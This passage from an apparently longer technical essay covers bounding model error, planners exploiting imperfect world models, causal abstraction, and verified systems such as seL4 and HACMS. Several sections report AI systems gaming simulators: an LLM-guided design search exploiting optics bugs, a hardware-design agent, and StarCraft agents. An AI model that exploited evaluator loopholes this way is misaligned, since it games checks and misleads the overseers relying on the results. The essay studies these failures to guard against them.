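This also affects the tank's relief valve. Adding the valve made the error budget a thousand times larger, but that assumed the valve fails independently of the model. Independence is more plausible for a valve, since Butler and Finelli accept it for hardware failures in electrically isolated units. But no test of feasible length can confirm it, so an engineer has to defend the assumption by examining the physical causes of failure.

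Testing faster than real time helps in some cases. If a program receives one input a month and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected test time of only 16 days. A physical tank can't be sped up, and a faster simulation of it tests the controller against the model without showing whether the model is right. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that anyone relying on scientific grounds can claim only fairly modest levels of reliability.

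Self-driving cars use machine learning to build a model of the road around them, but tests can cover only a small fraction of real situations. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, therefore recommend adding a simple guard with its own model, such as automatic emergency braking that only has to prevent forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Engineers can give strong assurance for such a guard because its task is narrow and it uses well-understood vehicle dynamics. The guard may still brake when it shouldn't, and it does nothing about other hazards.

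### Estimating the model's own error

Engineers can also use measurements to estimate how wrong a model is. In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed treating this error as an unknown function, the model discrepancy. In simplified form,

measurement = model output + discrepancy + measurement noise.

The discrepancy depends on the operating conditions. A modeller starts with an assumption about how large it is and how smoothly it varies, then updates that assumption with data. The modeller can then attribute part of a gap between the prediction and the gauge reading to the model itself, whereas calibration attributes all of it to the valve coefficient. But the data may not show how much of the gap comes from each, and different splits can give different predictions under new conditions.

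The main difficulty with rare events is that their estimated probability depends on an assumption about extreme errors. Suppose measurements put the standard deviation of the discrepancy between modelled and real pressure at 0.2 bar, and a controller keeps the modelled pressure at 9 bar. The tank reaches 10 bar if the modelled pressure is 1 bar too low, which is an error of five standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens about once in 3.5 million times. If they follow Student's *t*-distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same standard deviation, extreme errors are more common and this happens about once in 950 times. A few dozen measurements often wouldn't be enough to tell which distribution the errors follow.

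### Blind predictions of breaking metal

A better test of models is to have people commit to predictions before they see the results. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has organised several such contests. In the Sandia Fracture Challenges, teams receive measurements of a metal and the shape of a part they have never seen, then predict how the part will break.

The first contest, in 2012, had 13 teams. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, by Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, reports that three laboratories then tested the steel part and found that it cracked along one of two paths. Small differences in where the holes had been drilled determined which path the crack took.

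Fourteen teams entered the second contest, in 2014, which used a titanium sheet with notches and holes. *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) lists every prediction next to the measurements. When the laboratories pulled the sheet slowly, its peak load was between 19,410 and 19,870 newtons. None of the 14 teams' best estimates fell in that range, though eight would have if it were 10 per cent wider at each end. Twelve were too high, which is the more dangerous error because a part could fail below its predicted load. In the fast test, one estimate fell within the measured range and two others missed it by 10 newtons or less.

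The teams' error estimates were no more reliable. Ten teams gave a lower and an upper limit for the slow peak load, but only one of these intervals contained the measured values, and the other nine lay entirely outside the measured range. One of the nine was about ten times too low because the team had added up its forces incorrectly. Several teams also modeled the part as too stiff before it began to deform permanently, mostly because their simulations did not let it turn freely on its loading pins.

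*The third Sandia fracture challenge* (Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, 2019) reports better results for a 3D-printed steel part. All 21 teams predicted the correct crack path, and most came within 5 per cent of the peak load. Only two of the original predictions of the peak fell within the measured range, which was very narrow. Kramer and colleagues also say that two teams predicted the whole load curve within the experimental bounds, but their table puts both teams above those bounds at the largest of the four listed displacements. The part was already failing at that point, and predicted loads across the teams ranged from 0 to about 9 kilonewtons, while the measured load was 6.5.

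Predictions were also poor for some details on the part's surface. At one point the metal was slightly compressed at low load, while every team predicted that it would stretch or stay the same. (The strain was close to the smallest that the cameras could detect.)

In the fourth contest, which was internal to Sandia, five teams predicted how fast a punch must move to pierce an aluminium structure. In *The Fourth Sandia Fracture Challenge* (2023), Kramer, Ivanoff and colleagues report that the best first predictions were off by 20 to 30 per cent. One team reduced its error to 3 per cent, but only after seeing the first results.

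These contests give a realistic idea of typical errors on an unfamiliar problem, and they support using generous margins. If a designer had divided every predicted peak load in the second contest by 1.5, only one of the 28 results would have exceeded the part's real strength. But one failure in 28 is far from 1 in 100,000, and a handful of contests can't show how often larger errors occur.

### Guarantees from samples

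Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound the next one with a stated probability, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Suppose an engineer runs the tank 99 times and records how far each run's highest pressure exceeds the prediction. If the next run is exchangeable with these, meaning that the 100 runs were equally likely to occur in any order, its error has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest (ignoring ties). The engineer can therefore use the largest recorded error as a safety margin, which the next run has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding.

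For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the same argument needs 99,999 runs. This is fewer than the 300,000 under the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the sets of test runs the engineer might have collected, and some sets give a margin that is too small. Conformal prediction is useful for setting an everyday margin, but it does not solve the shortage of data on rare events.

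Robotics researchers have a similar problem when they train a controller in simulation and then use it on a real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid estimate of real performance. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 10,000 simulated trials, and 50 paired trials, each run both in simulation and on the real robot, show that the simulator overstates its success by 10 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 80 per cent, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 differences between simulated and real results. If the paired results barely agree from trial to trial, these differences vary so much that simulation doesn't improve the estimate. The paper gives an example where the gap is too large for simulation to help.

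Other methods, such as the one in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), bound the one-step difference between a model and the average behaviour of a noisy system. The bound holds at a stated confidence for every state, including states that nobody sampled, but it relies on a Lipschitz constant. It applies to the average next state, so it doesn't limit a rare large jump. Also, if the method produces a false bound up to 1 per cent of the time, that chance of error alone is 1,000 times the tank's permitted risk.

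*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves that the expected safety cost of a controller on the real machine is at most

*d* + *L* · *ε*(*N*),

where *d* is the limit used in training, *L* is a Lipschitz constant, and *ε*(*N*) is the average error that remains in the estimated properties of the machine after *N* real samples. If the cost were the probability of a burst, *L* · *ε*(*N*) would have to be well below 10⁻⁵. With *L* = 1, an average error of 0.001 would already allow a risk of 1 in 1,000.

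*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) starts with a controller that already runs the real system safely and uses real data to decide whether a newly trained one may replace it. The guarantee covers an unlimited series of replacements and does not require an accurate simulator, because a poor one only increases the amount of real data needed. This helps considerably where a safe controller exists, but someone has to show that the first one is safe. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the only evidence is how often the tank bursts, showing this still takes decades of running.

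All these guarantees assume that deployment conditions resemble those in the data. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a robot can keep succeeding at its task on new hardware even though a safety assumption no longer holds, for example because the sensors are noisier or objects slide differently. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, cites versions of conformal prediction for changing conditions. One version gives more weight to the tests that best match the new conditions, which requires knowing how much more common each condition has become. Another widens the margin after errors occur, which is too late if the first error bursts the tank.

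If deployment differs from the tests by 0.001 in total variation distance, a tested risk of 1 in 100,000 can become about 1 in 1,000. A bound on the ratio of each situation's probability in deployment to its probability in the tests is much more useful. If no situation is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the tests, the risk is at most ten times the tested one, and the rule of three's bound rises from 3/*n* to 30/*n*. But the ratio has no bound for a situation that never occurred in the tests, and a planner that searches for unusual actions may create such situations.

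## Does the bound hold when a planner searches the coarse model for plans?

A planner is a program that tries many courses of action in a world model and picks the one with the best predicted result. This search makes model errors more dangerous. The planner may pick a plan because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the model's error on the chosen plan can be larger than the typical error measured by tests on typical actions.

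### Why the winning plan is overrated

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's prediction of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which is the one the model overestimates most, by about 3.2 on average. The average overestimate is 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million. A more thorough search therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less reliable.

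The search can still be worthwhile. If the plans' true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's predicted value is on average 4.6 higher than a typical plan's. Half of this difference is real, so the winner's true value is about 2.3 higher.

For safety, a single large error can matter more than many small ones. Suppose a model of the nitrogen tank is exactly right about 999 plans but doesn't predict that the remaining one bursts the tank. Choosing a plan at random bursts the tank one time in 1,000. But if the dangerous plan also fills the tank fastest, a planner that searches for the fastest plan picks it every time.

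A bound that covers every plan survives the search. If no prediction is off by more than *B*, the chosen plan is overrated by at most *B*, and

true(chosen) ≥ predicted(chosen) − *B* ≥ predicted(best) − *B* ≥ true(best) − 2*B*,

where "best" is the plan with the highest true value. A sound abstraction also keeps its guarantee, because it covers every permitted action. An average error over test runs gives no such protection, and neither does a bound proved for one particular controller.

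Bounds estimated from samples need an adjustment when a planner chooses among many plans. If each of 1,000 plans has a risk limit that holds with 95 per cent confidence, about 50 of the limits may be too low, and a planner that looks for low risk will favour those plans. For 95 per cent confidence that all 1,000 limits hold, each needs 99.995 per cent confidence. Under the rule of three, this raises the number of failure-free tests per plan from 3/*p* to about 9.9/*p*, where *p* is the risk limit. That is practical for a short list of plans, but a planner that can move a valve to any position at any moment can choose from infinitely many plans, so samples alone are not enough.

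### Loopholes in hand-built simulators

Researchers first noticed the problem with evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring designs in each generation and vary them. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts:

- Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swim. The simulator's integration errors grew during fast motion, and some creatures gained free energy by twitching small body parts.
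- In a 1997 experiment on braking an aircraft as it lands on a ship, some evolved controllers applied a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the simulator registered a perfectly gentle landing.
- A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model didn't forbid.

The carbon model was well tested, but not with atoms in the same place. Lehman and colleagues selected their cases from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such exploits occur.

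AI systems that write code now find similar loopholes. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model write programs that generate shapes for solar panels, and scored the shapes with an optics simulator. The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated unsupported in the air. After a patch ruled this out, the next search produced slivers less than a millimetre wide. The simulator failed to register these as obstacles, so light passed through solid material. After this was fixed too, the best design with the same panel area as an open cube designed earlier by humans collected 2.9 per cent more energy than the cube.

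*ArchAgent* (2026) reports that an AI system for designing computer hardware exploited a loophole in a simulator that could not check whether a computation was correct. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes StarCraft II agents that left the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them.

### Planning in learned world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested planners on three published world models that predict, in compressed form, what a camera will show after a series of actions. The main planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples new ones similar to them, for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the real environment (itself a simulation) after every round. In one task, with 148 problems, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall:

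| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. After 30 rounds, the planner's final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted cost was also almost useless for telling the failed plans from the successful ones.

Tian and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units per unit of action, but the stored positions recorded only one. The model therefore predicted that each action would move the agent half as far as it did, and the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's error on ordinary validation data had looked normal. When they retrained the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39 to 82 per cent.

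Not every planner has this problem. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8 per cent. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares the rewards a model predicted for each plan with those the plan earned. The predictions were too high for every planner, by about 2 points on the shortest planning horizon. But a planner that combined gradient-based optimisation with random sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did.

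A model can also be more accurate on average and still produce worse controllers. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) took a published model of a four-legged robot in which controllers can learn to walk, and trained 18 copies of it further on data from a separate physics simulator. All 18 predicted that simulator's motion better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet controllers trained in 13 of the copies failed in the physics simulator. One-step accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which model was safe to train in, though this doesn't prove that the controllers were exploiting errors.

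### Can an imperfect model be safe to plan in?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable for systems with finitely many states and actions. If a planner can make small adjustments to its action probabilities in every direction, the model is exploitable unless it ranks all the available policies correctly or either the model's ranking or the true ranking rates them all equally. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

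The result sounds worse than it is, since a reversal may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also bounds the size of reversals. Suppose that each reward lies between 0 and 1, and that the model's transition probabilities are within *δ* of the true ones in total variation for every state and action. Then no two policies are reversed by more than *ε* in both the model and reality if the planning horizon 1/(1 − *γ*) is at most

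*H* = ½ [1 + *ε* + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)].

For small *δ*, the safe horizon is roughly √(*ε*/*δ*). With *δ* = 0.001 and *ε* = 0.1, that is about 10 steps, and planning twice as far ahead requires a *δ* about a quarter as large. No longer horizon is safe for every model with the same *δ*. The bound holds for any planner, however thoroughly it searches, because *δ* is a maximum over all actions.

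### Does the coarse model predict the effects of actions?

A high gauge reading predicts high pressure, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change the pressure. A planner needs to distinguish these cases, which it can't do with a model that only predicts what an observer will see. Causal models make the distinction because they also describe interventions, in which someone sets a variable from outside.

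Causal abstraction asks whether a coarse model predicts the effects of interventions as the detailed model does. In the definition that Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use, a map *τ* turns each detailed state into a coarse state. A second map, *ω*, turns each permitted intervention on the detailed model into one on the coarse model. For a permitted intervention *i* and background conditions *u*, there are two ways to reach a coarse result. One can run the detailed model *M*_L and summarise its outcome with *τ*, or translate *i* and *u* first and run the coarse model *M*_H. The abstraction is exact if both always give the same result. It is approximate with error *α* if

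distance(*τ*(*M*_L(*u*, *i*)), *M*_H(*u*′, *ω*(*i*))) ≤ *α*

for every permitted *i* and every *u*, where *u*′ is the coarse version of *u*.

The claim must specify which interventions are permitted. Some detailed interventions have no coarse counterpart, and one coarse intervention can stand for many detailed ones. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70 °F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could in principle produce that average, but nobody means that by setting the temperature. In the tank, an even heater and a hot jet aimed at a weld could raise the average temperature by the same amount. A model that predicts only the average pressure may be accurate for both, while one that predicts whether the weld holds may be accurate only for the heater.

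*α* is the worst-case error over the permitted interventions, so the bound holds for whichever one the planner picks. Beckers and colleagues also define versions for random systems that average the error over background conditions, and one of these also averages over the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. That average is reasonable if a heater's fan always spreads the warmth. But if one way of heating in 1,000 gives an error of 10 bar and the others give none, the average error is 0.01 bar, and a planner that controls the heater in detail can choose the way that gives the 10 bar error.

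An exact abstraction followed by an approximation with error *α* gives an approximate abstraction with error *α*. If the approximation comes first, the error can reach *kα*, where *k* is the largest factor by which *τ* stretches the gap between the two detailed models' results. The same kind of magnification occurs when errors pass between levels. Checking a coarse model one pair of variables at a time can miss errors. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (2023) gives an example in which the effects of *X* on *Y* and of *Y* on *Z* have no error, but the effect of *X* on *Z* does.

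Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, prove that errors add at most linearly along a chain if the modeller measures them by Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is based on how much one observation reveals, on average, about which of two models produced it. If *f* and *g* are successive abstractions,

error(*f* then *g*) ≤ error(*f*) + error(*g*).

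With relative entropy, the total error can exceed the sum of the errors from each step. In their example, two air conditioners affect a temperature on a scale from 1 to 100, and a modeller removes the influence of one and then the other. With both machines at their top setting, the two steps have relative entropies of 0.22 and 0.39, but the total is 1.52. From their formulas, the original model gives a 39 per cent chance of a temperature above 1, and the final model gives about 1 per cent. In Jensen–Shannon distance, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, which is less than their sum.

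Linear addition makes long chains manageable, but this distance, like total variation distance, can be small even when two models differ greatly on the probability of rare harm. If two models are 0.01 apart, an event that is impossible in one can have a probability of 2 in 10,000 in the other, 20 times the tank's limit.

### Total cholesterol

Doctors once treated total cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts that diet experiments gave conflicting results. Some found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol combines two types, LDL, which is harmful in the textbook explanation, and HDL, which is protective, so the effect of raising the total depends on which type a diet raises.

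*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a small model of this in which LDL and HDL cholesterol are each either 0 or 1. The probability of disease is 0.9 when LDL is 1 and HDL is 0, and 0.1 when the values are swapped. Total cholesterol is 1 in both cases, so any single prediction for "set the total to 1" must be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them, and more data can't reduce that minimum.

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, state that two detailed values may share a coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. For variables that violate this condition, such as total cholesterol, they treat the lost detail as random. If half the diets raise LDL and half raise HDL, the model predicts a probability of 0.5. This is correct as long as the mix of diets stays the same, but a planner that chooses the diets can change the mix.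 Rischel and Weichwald instead ask the modeller to list the ways people will carry out each coarse intervention. If the list contains only diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL, total cholesterol may be an adequate variable.

Splitting total cholesterol into HDL and LDL doesn't fully solve the problem. *Unravelling HDL* reports that in a trial with 15,067 patients, the drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered LDL by nearly 25 per cent. A planner using the textbook model would have picked it. But the rate of cardiovascular events was 25 per cent higher in patients on the drug than in those on a placebo. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) attributes the drug's withdrawal to unexpected effects elsewhere in the body that increased the risk of death. According to *High-Density Lipoprotein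 Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease*, genetic studies and later trials also suggest that HDL cholesterol is a marker of risk, and that raising it may not protect anyone.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to restrict the planner's actions. A mechanical stop on the tank's valve, for example, rules out extreme flows whatever the planner computes. But limits on single actions still leave a huge number of possible sequences. A valve with two positions and one decision per minute allows about 10¹⁸ different plans in an hour. Tian and colleagues kept every action within the range of the training data. Of the problems the planner solved in the task with the wall, the share it later lost fell from 52 to 37 per cent. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, that share stayed at 16 per cent, because the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.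 The success rate in the cube task fell from 64 to 61 per cent.

A worst-case bound over all permitted policies is the only remedy here that keeps a proof valid however hard the planner searches. The bound is loose because it must allow for errors on plans that nobody would choose. The designer can tighten it by permitting fewer actions, so the first two remedies work well together. The bound also can't cover physics that the detailed model omits, such as the reaction at the tank wall, which a planner may trigger by choosing cheaper, impure nitrogen.

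Pessimism lowers a plan's score where data are thin, commonly by training several networks and penalising plans on which they disagree. This penalty raised success in the task with the wall from 39 to 61 per cent, but networks trained on the same wrong positions can share an error. Singh found that disagreement ranked a robot model's errors well but badly understated their size. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. A penalty based on such numbers can help a planner avoid poor plans, but it doesn't provide an error bound. *SAFER* (2026), which concerns self-driving cars, points out another drawback, which is that a planner that stays close to its data misses any improvement beyond them.

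Tian and colleagues' best result without retraining the model came from a consistency check. A small network infers the actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. The check raised success in the task with the wall to 76 per cent and added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time in the tasks where they measured it. It didn't significantly help planners that rarely lost a solved problem.

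Engineers can also let the planner fail and retrain the model on the failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), one model predicted that a robot's gripper would pick up a cube even when it had missed. Retraining on the planner's own attempts raised success on the harder problems from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent, and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent for a second model. This is practical when a failure means a dropped cube, but not when it could mean a burst tank.

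## Where have guarantees survived the passage between levels?

A bound that covers every permitted action tends to be loose when people derive it for a system they didn't design. Engineers have obtained much tighter bounds, and sometimes exact ones, by building the lower level so that the upper description holds, most successfully in computer chips.

### How a logic gate removes errors

A programmer treats a chip as a machine that handles zeros and ones, but its wires carry voltages, and these are never exactly right. In TTL, a long-used family of 5-volt chips, an inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0 under two rules:

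- If the input is at most 0.8 volts, the output is at least 2.4 volts.
- If the input is at least 2.0 volts, the output is at most 0.4 volts.

A gate that sends a 0 therefore puts out at most 0.4 volts, while the next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. Engineers call the difference of 0.4 volts the noise margin. The margin for a 1 is the same, since 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4.

Suppose interference adds an error of up to 0.3 volts on every wire in a chain of 1,000 gates. If each stage passed on the voltage it received, the errors could add up to 300 volts. With inverters, a 0 reaches the next gate at no more than 0.7 volts. That gate reads it correctly and puts out a fresh signal within the limits, so the last gate receives a signal as clean as the second gate did. The bits are exactly right, so the level above inherits no error.

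This is contraction, but only in two ranges. While the input rises from 0.8 to 2.0 volts, the output has to fall by at least 2 volts, so here the inverter stretches differences. Designers use a clock to keep this range from causing trouble. Circuits read a wire only after its voltage has had time to settle. (A signal from outside, such as a button press, can arrive at any moment and catch a circuit in the middle range. Waiting longer makes this failure extremely rare but can't rule it out.)

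Real noise has no fixed maximum, so a small risk remains. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04 volts, it exceeds the margin in a given direction with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. A chip with a billion gates, each switching a billion times a second, would then make an error about every 36 hours. With a standard deviation of 0.03 volts, it would make one about every 400 trillion years. A slightly larger margin relative to the noise therefore makes errors much rarer, provided that the noise follows a bell curve and nobody is producing it on purpose.

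### A verified kernel

Software runs several levels above a computer's voltages, and the best-known case of proofs that link such levels is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. One proof shows that seL4's roughly 10,000 lines of C code do only what a formal specification allows, so the specification is a sound abstraction of the code. On some processors, another proof extends this to the binary code that the machine runs. Further proofs show that one application can't change another's data, block its resources or learn its secrets without permission. According to the seL4 project, the company Proofcraft completed the proof about secrets for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026.

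The developers of the seL4 kernel report that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in its verified code since they finished proving functional correctness in 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code, including its startup code and the assumptions about hardware. The same project maintained both the verified and unverified code, so careful programming alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

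seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of caches (small, fast memories that hold recently used data), and hardware that behaves as modelled. One of these assumptions turned out to be false. In July 2026 seL4 (2026) disclosed, in the notes to version 16.0.0, that a program with enough privileges could crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors through a cache operation. The bug affected every earlier version, including verified configurations, because the proofs assume that cache maintenance works.

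Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, show the same pattern. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a research team found 325 bugs in C compilers by testing them with random programs. One was CompCert, which works in more than ten passes and has a proof for each. Its bugs were in an unverified part and in the model of the hardware, at either end of the series of proved passes, and the guarantee held across the passes themselves.

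Such proofs take a lot of work. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says that the original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, and that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The proofs cover only a single processor core, and they also leave a gap at the top level. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that what a developer would expect from the kernel's manual is "not quite yet what's been proved".

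### Six weeks to break in

DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested verified software on real vehicles in its HACMS programme. At the start, professional attackers spent six weeks with the vehicles and their source code. They found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took over a quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, including about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and proved that it drops any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and did not break in.

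In the second, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide the mission computer into two partitions, one for verified code and one for Linux with an unverified camera program. They gave the attackers full control of the Linux partition, as if a break-in had already succeeded. During a flight the attackers destroyed the camera program, but they couldn't leave the partition or disturb the flight. Boeing configured an unmanned helicopter, large enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. Heiser adds that in 2021 DARPA invited people at the DEF CON hacker conference to steal a drone that ran seL4, and nobody succeeded.

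The attackers knew the design and all the source code, so their failure to break in over six weeks is good evidence that the software's assumptions held. It can't show that no attack exists, and the rules excluded attacks on the hardware, so the tests did not cover the level below the proofs. Ammann cites HACMS to support ARIA's choice to begin with cybersecurity, and expects AI to reduce the cost of the proofs.

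### Effects from below the model

Two discoveries about ordinary hardware show how a lower level can undercut a correct proof. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, in rows of cells packed close together. Software relies on each row staying unchanged when other rows are used. But repeatedly using one row can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer.

Each memory access is ordinary and permitted, but an attacker can choose a harmful pattern of accesses, much as a planner can combine harmless steps into a plan that its model mispredicts. Manufacturers have included defences since DDR4 memory, but *PVAC* (2026) reports that carefully designed patterns can still get past them. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" for seL4's guarantees if someone makes the hardware misbehave in this way.

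Spectre exploits the way modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work has already changed the caches. This affects how long later operations take, and another program can sometimes infer secret data from the timing. Sison explains that these effects lie below the traditional interface between hardware and software, which specifies what each instruction computes but not how long it takes.

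Rowhammer makes an assumption of the proofs false, so the theorems no longer apply to the machine. Spectre leaves the theorem about secrets true, but the theorem covers only the channels in the model. The coarse-graining left time out of the model, although secrecy depends on it. The developers knew about this gap, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that the kernel's confidentiality proofs explicitly exclude timing.

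Sison's group wants to close the gap by changing the hardware. Before the kernel switches from one program to another, every hidden part of the processor's state must either belong to one program alone or return to a known condition, and the switch must always take the same time. The commercial x86 and Arm chips the group examined lacked instructions for some of this. A research processor now has them, including one that clears all the hidden state in a core and then waits until a fixed moment. With such an instruction, the proof doesn't need to describe how the caches work internally. The group found it infeasible to verify one of its software workarounds without that description.

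### Planning simply and tracking in detail

Guarantees about robot motion must allow for some error, because the lower level is a physical vehicle. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed planning with a very simple model and following the plan with a detailed one. Before the robot moves, a program computes the largest distance that can ever separate the two models' positions. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by that distance. If the simple model's path avoids the enlarged obstacles, the detailed model's path avoids the real ones.

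A vehicle on a straight track shows where the distance comes from. Suppose the planner's point moves at up to 0.5 metres per second and can reverse instantly, while the vehicle can change its speed by only 1 metre per second every second. If both are moving at 0.5 metres per second when the point reverses, the vehicle needs one second to match it, and their relative position shifts by 0.5 metres in that time. A vehicle that started exactly on the point would end up 0.5 metres away. A better controller keeps the vehicle 0.25 metres behind the point at full speed, so after the reversal it is 0.25 metres off on the other side. No controller can do better, so the bound is 0.25 metres. Halving the point's top speed cuts the bound to a quarter of its value, so restricting the planner's speed can make the guarantee much tighter.

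*FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that generalises the method, solves this problem for realistic vehicles. It models the problem as a game in which the vehicle chases the planner's point while the point and the wind both act to widen the gap. Because the bound is computed for the worst possible movement of the point, it covers every plan, however thoroughly the planner searches.

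| Detailed model | Planning model | Error bound | Error in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5 variables | 3 variables | 0.065 | below 0.05 |
| Quadrotor, 10 variables | 3 variables | 0.9 m | below 0.9 m |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | 4 variables | at least 1.11 m, growing with time | below 0.45 m |

These bounds are much tighter than many in earlier sections, where a proved risk could be hundreds of times the observed one. But a bound of 0.9 metres on each side still means the planner must treat any gap narrower than 1.8 metres as closed. In the last case, the vehicle can't always keep up with the planning model, so the bound grows during each plan. Using the smaller early values instead of one fixed bound shortened a flight from 14.6 to 13.4 seconds.

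The computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables. For the car, which has five, it took 23 hours on a grid of about 55 million points, and Chen and colleagues describe this as the limit for the method. They could handle the quadrotor's ten variables only because its equations split into independent groups of at most four.

All three results come from simulations, although other experiments have used the method on real robots. The theorem assumes perfect sensing, disturbances within stated limits, and a detailed model that represents the vehicle perfectly. It rigorously links two models, but how closely the detailed model matches the real vehicle has to be measured.

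### Safety from a reduced model

Later work asks when a safety proof for a simple model carries over without a fixed error bound. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, derive a known condition from a general theory of how systems combine. Let *b* be the safety margin in the simple model, which is positive or zero as long as the system is safe, and let *V* ≥ 0 measure the tracking error. Suppose that

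d*V*/d*t* ≤ −*λV* and d*b*/d*t* ≥ −*αb* − *γV*,

with positive constants. The tracking error then fades at a rate of at least *λ*. The safety controller lets the margin shrink at a rate of at most *α*, apart from an allowance for the tracking error. Now let *H* = (*λ* − *α*)*b* − *γV*. If *λ* is greater than *α*, the two conditions give

d*H*/d*t* ≥ −(*λ* − *α*)(*αb* + *γV*) + *λγV* = −*αH*.

So if *H* starts at zero or above, it can shrink towards zero but never cross it. Then *b* is always at least *γV*/(*λ* − *α*), and the full system stays safe.

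The vehicle must therefore correct its tracking errors faster than the controller uses up the margin. With *α* = *γ* = 1 and *λ* = 3, the system is safe if its margin starts at no less than half of *V*. With *λ* = 1.1, the margin has to start at no less than ten times *V*, which rules out many more starting positions.

*Constructive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Underactuated Systems* (2026) stacks three models in this way. It subtracts an allowance for the tracking error of each of the other two layers from the simplest model's margin, so the allowances add up along the chain. *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures* (2026) derives topological obstacles that can prevent a mechanical system from having any simple model that is both safe and possible to track. Practice also often falls short of the theorems. According to *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control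 with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2024), engineers approximate some of the terms conservatively and then show safety by experiment.

### Contracts between components

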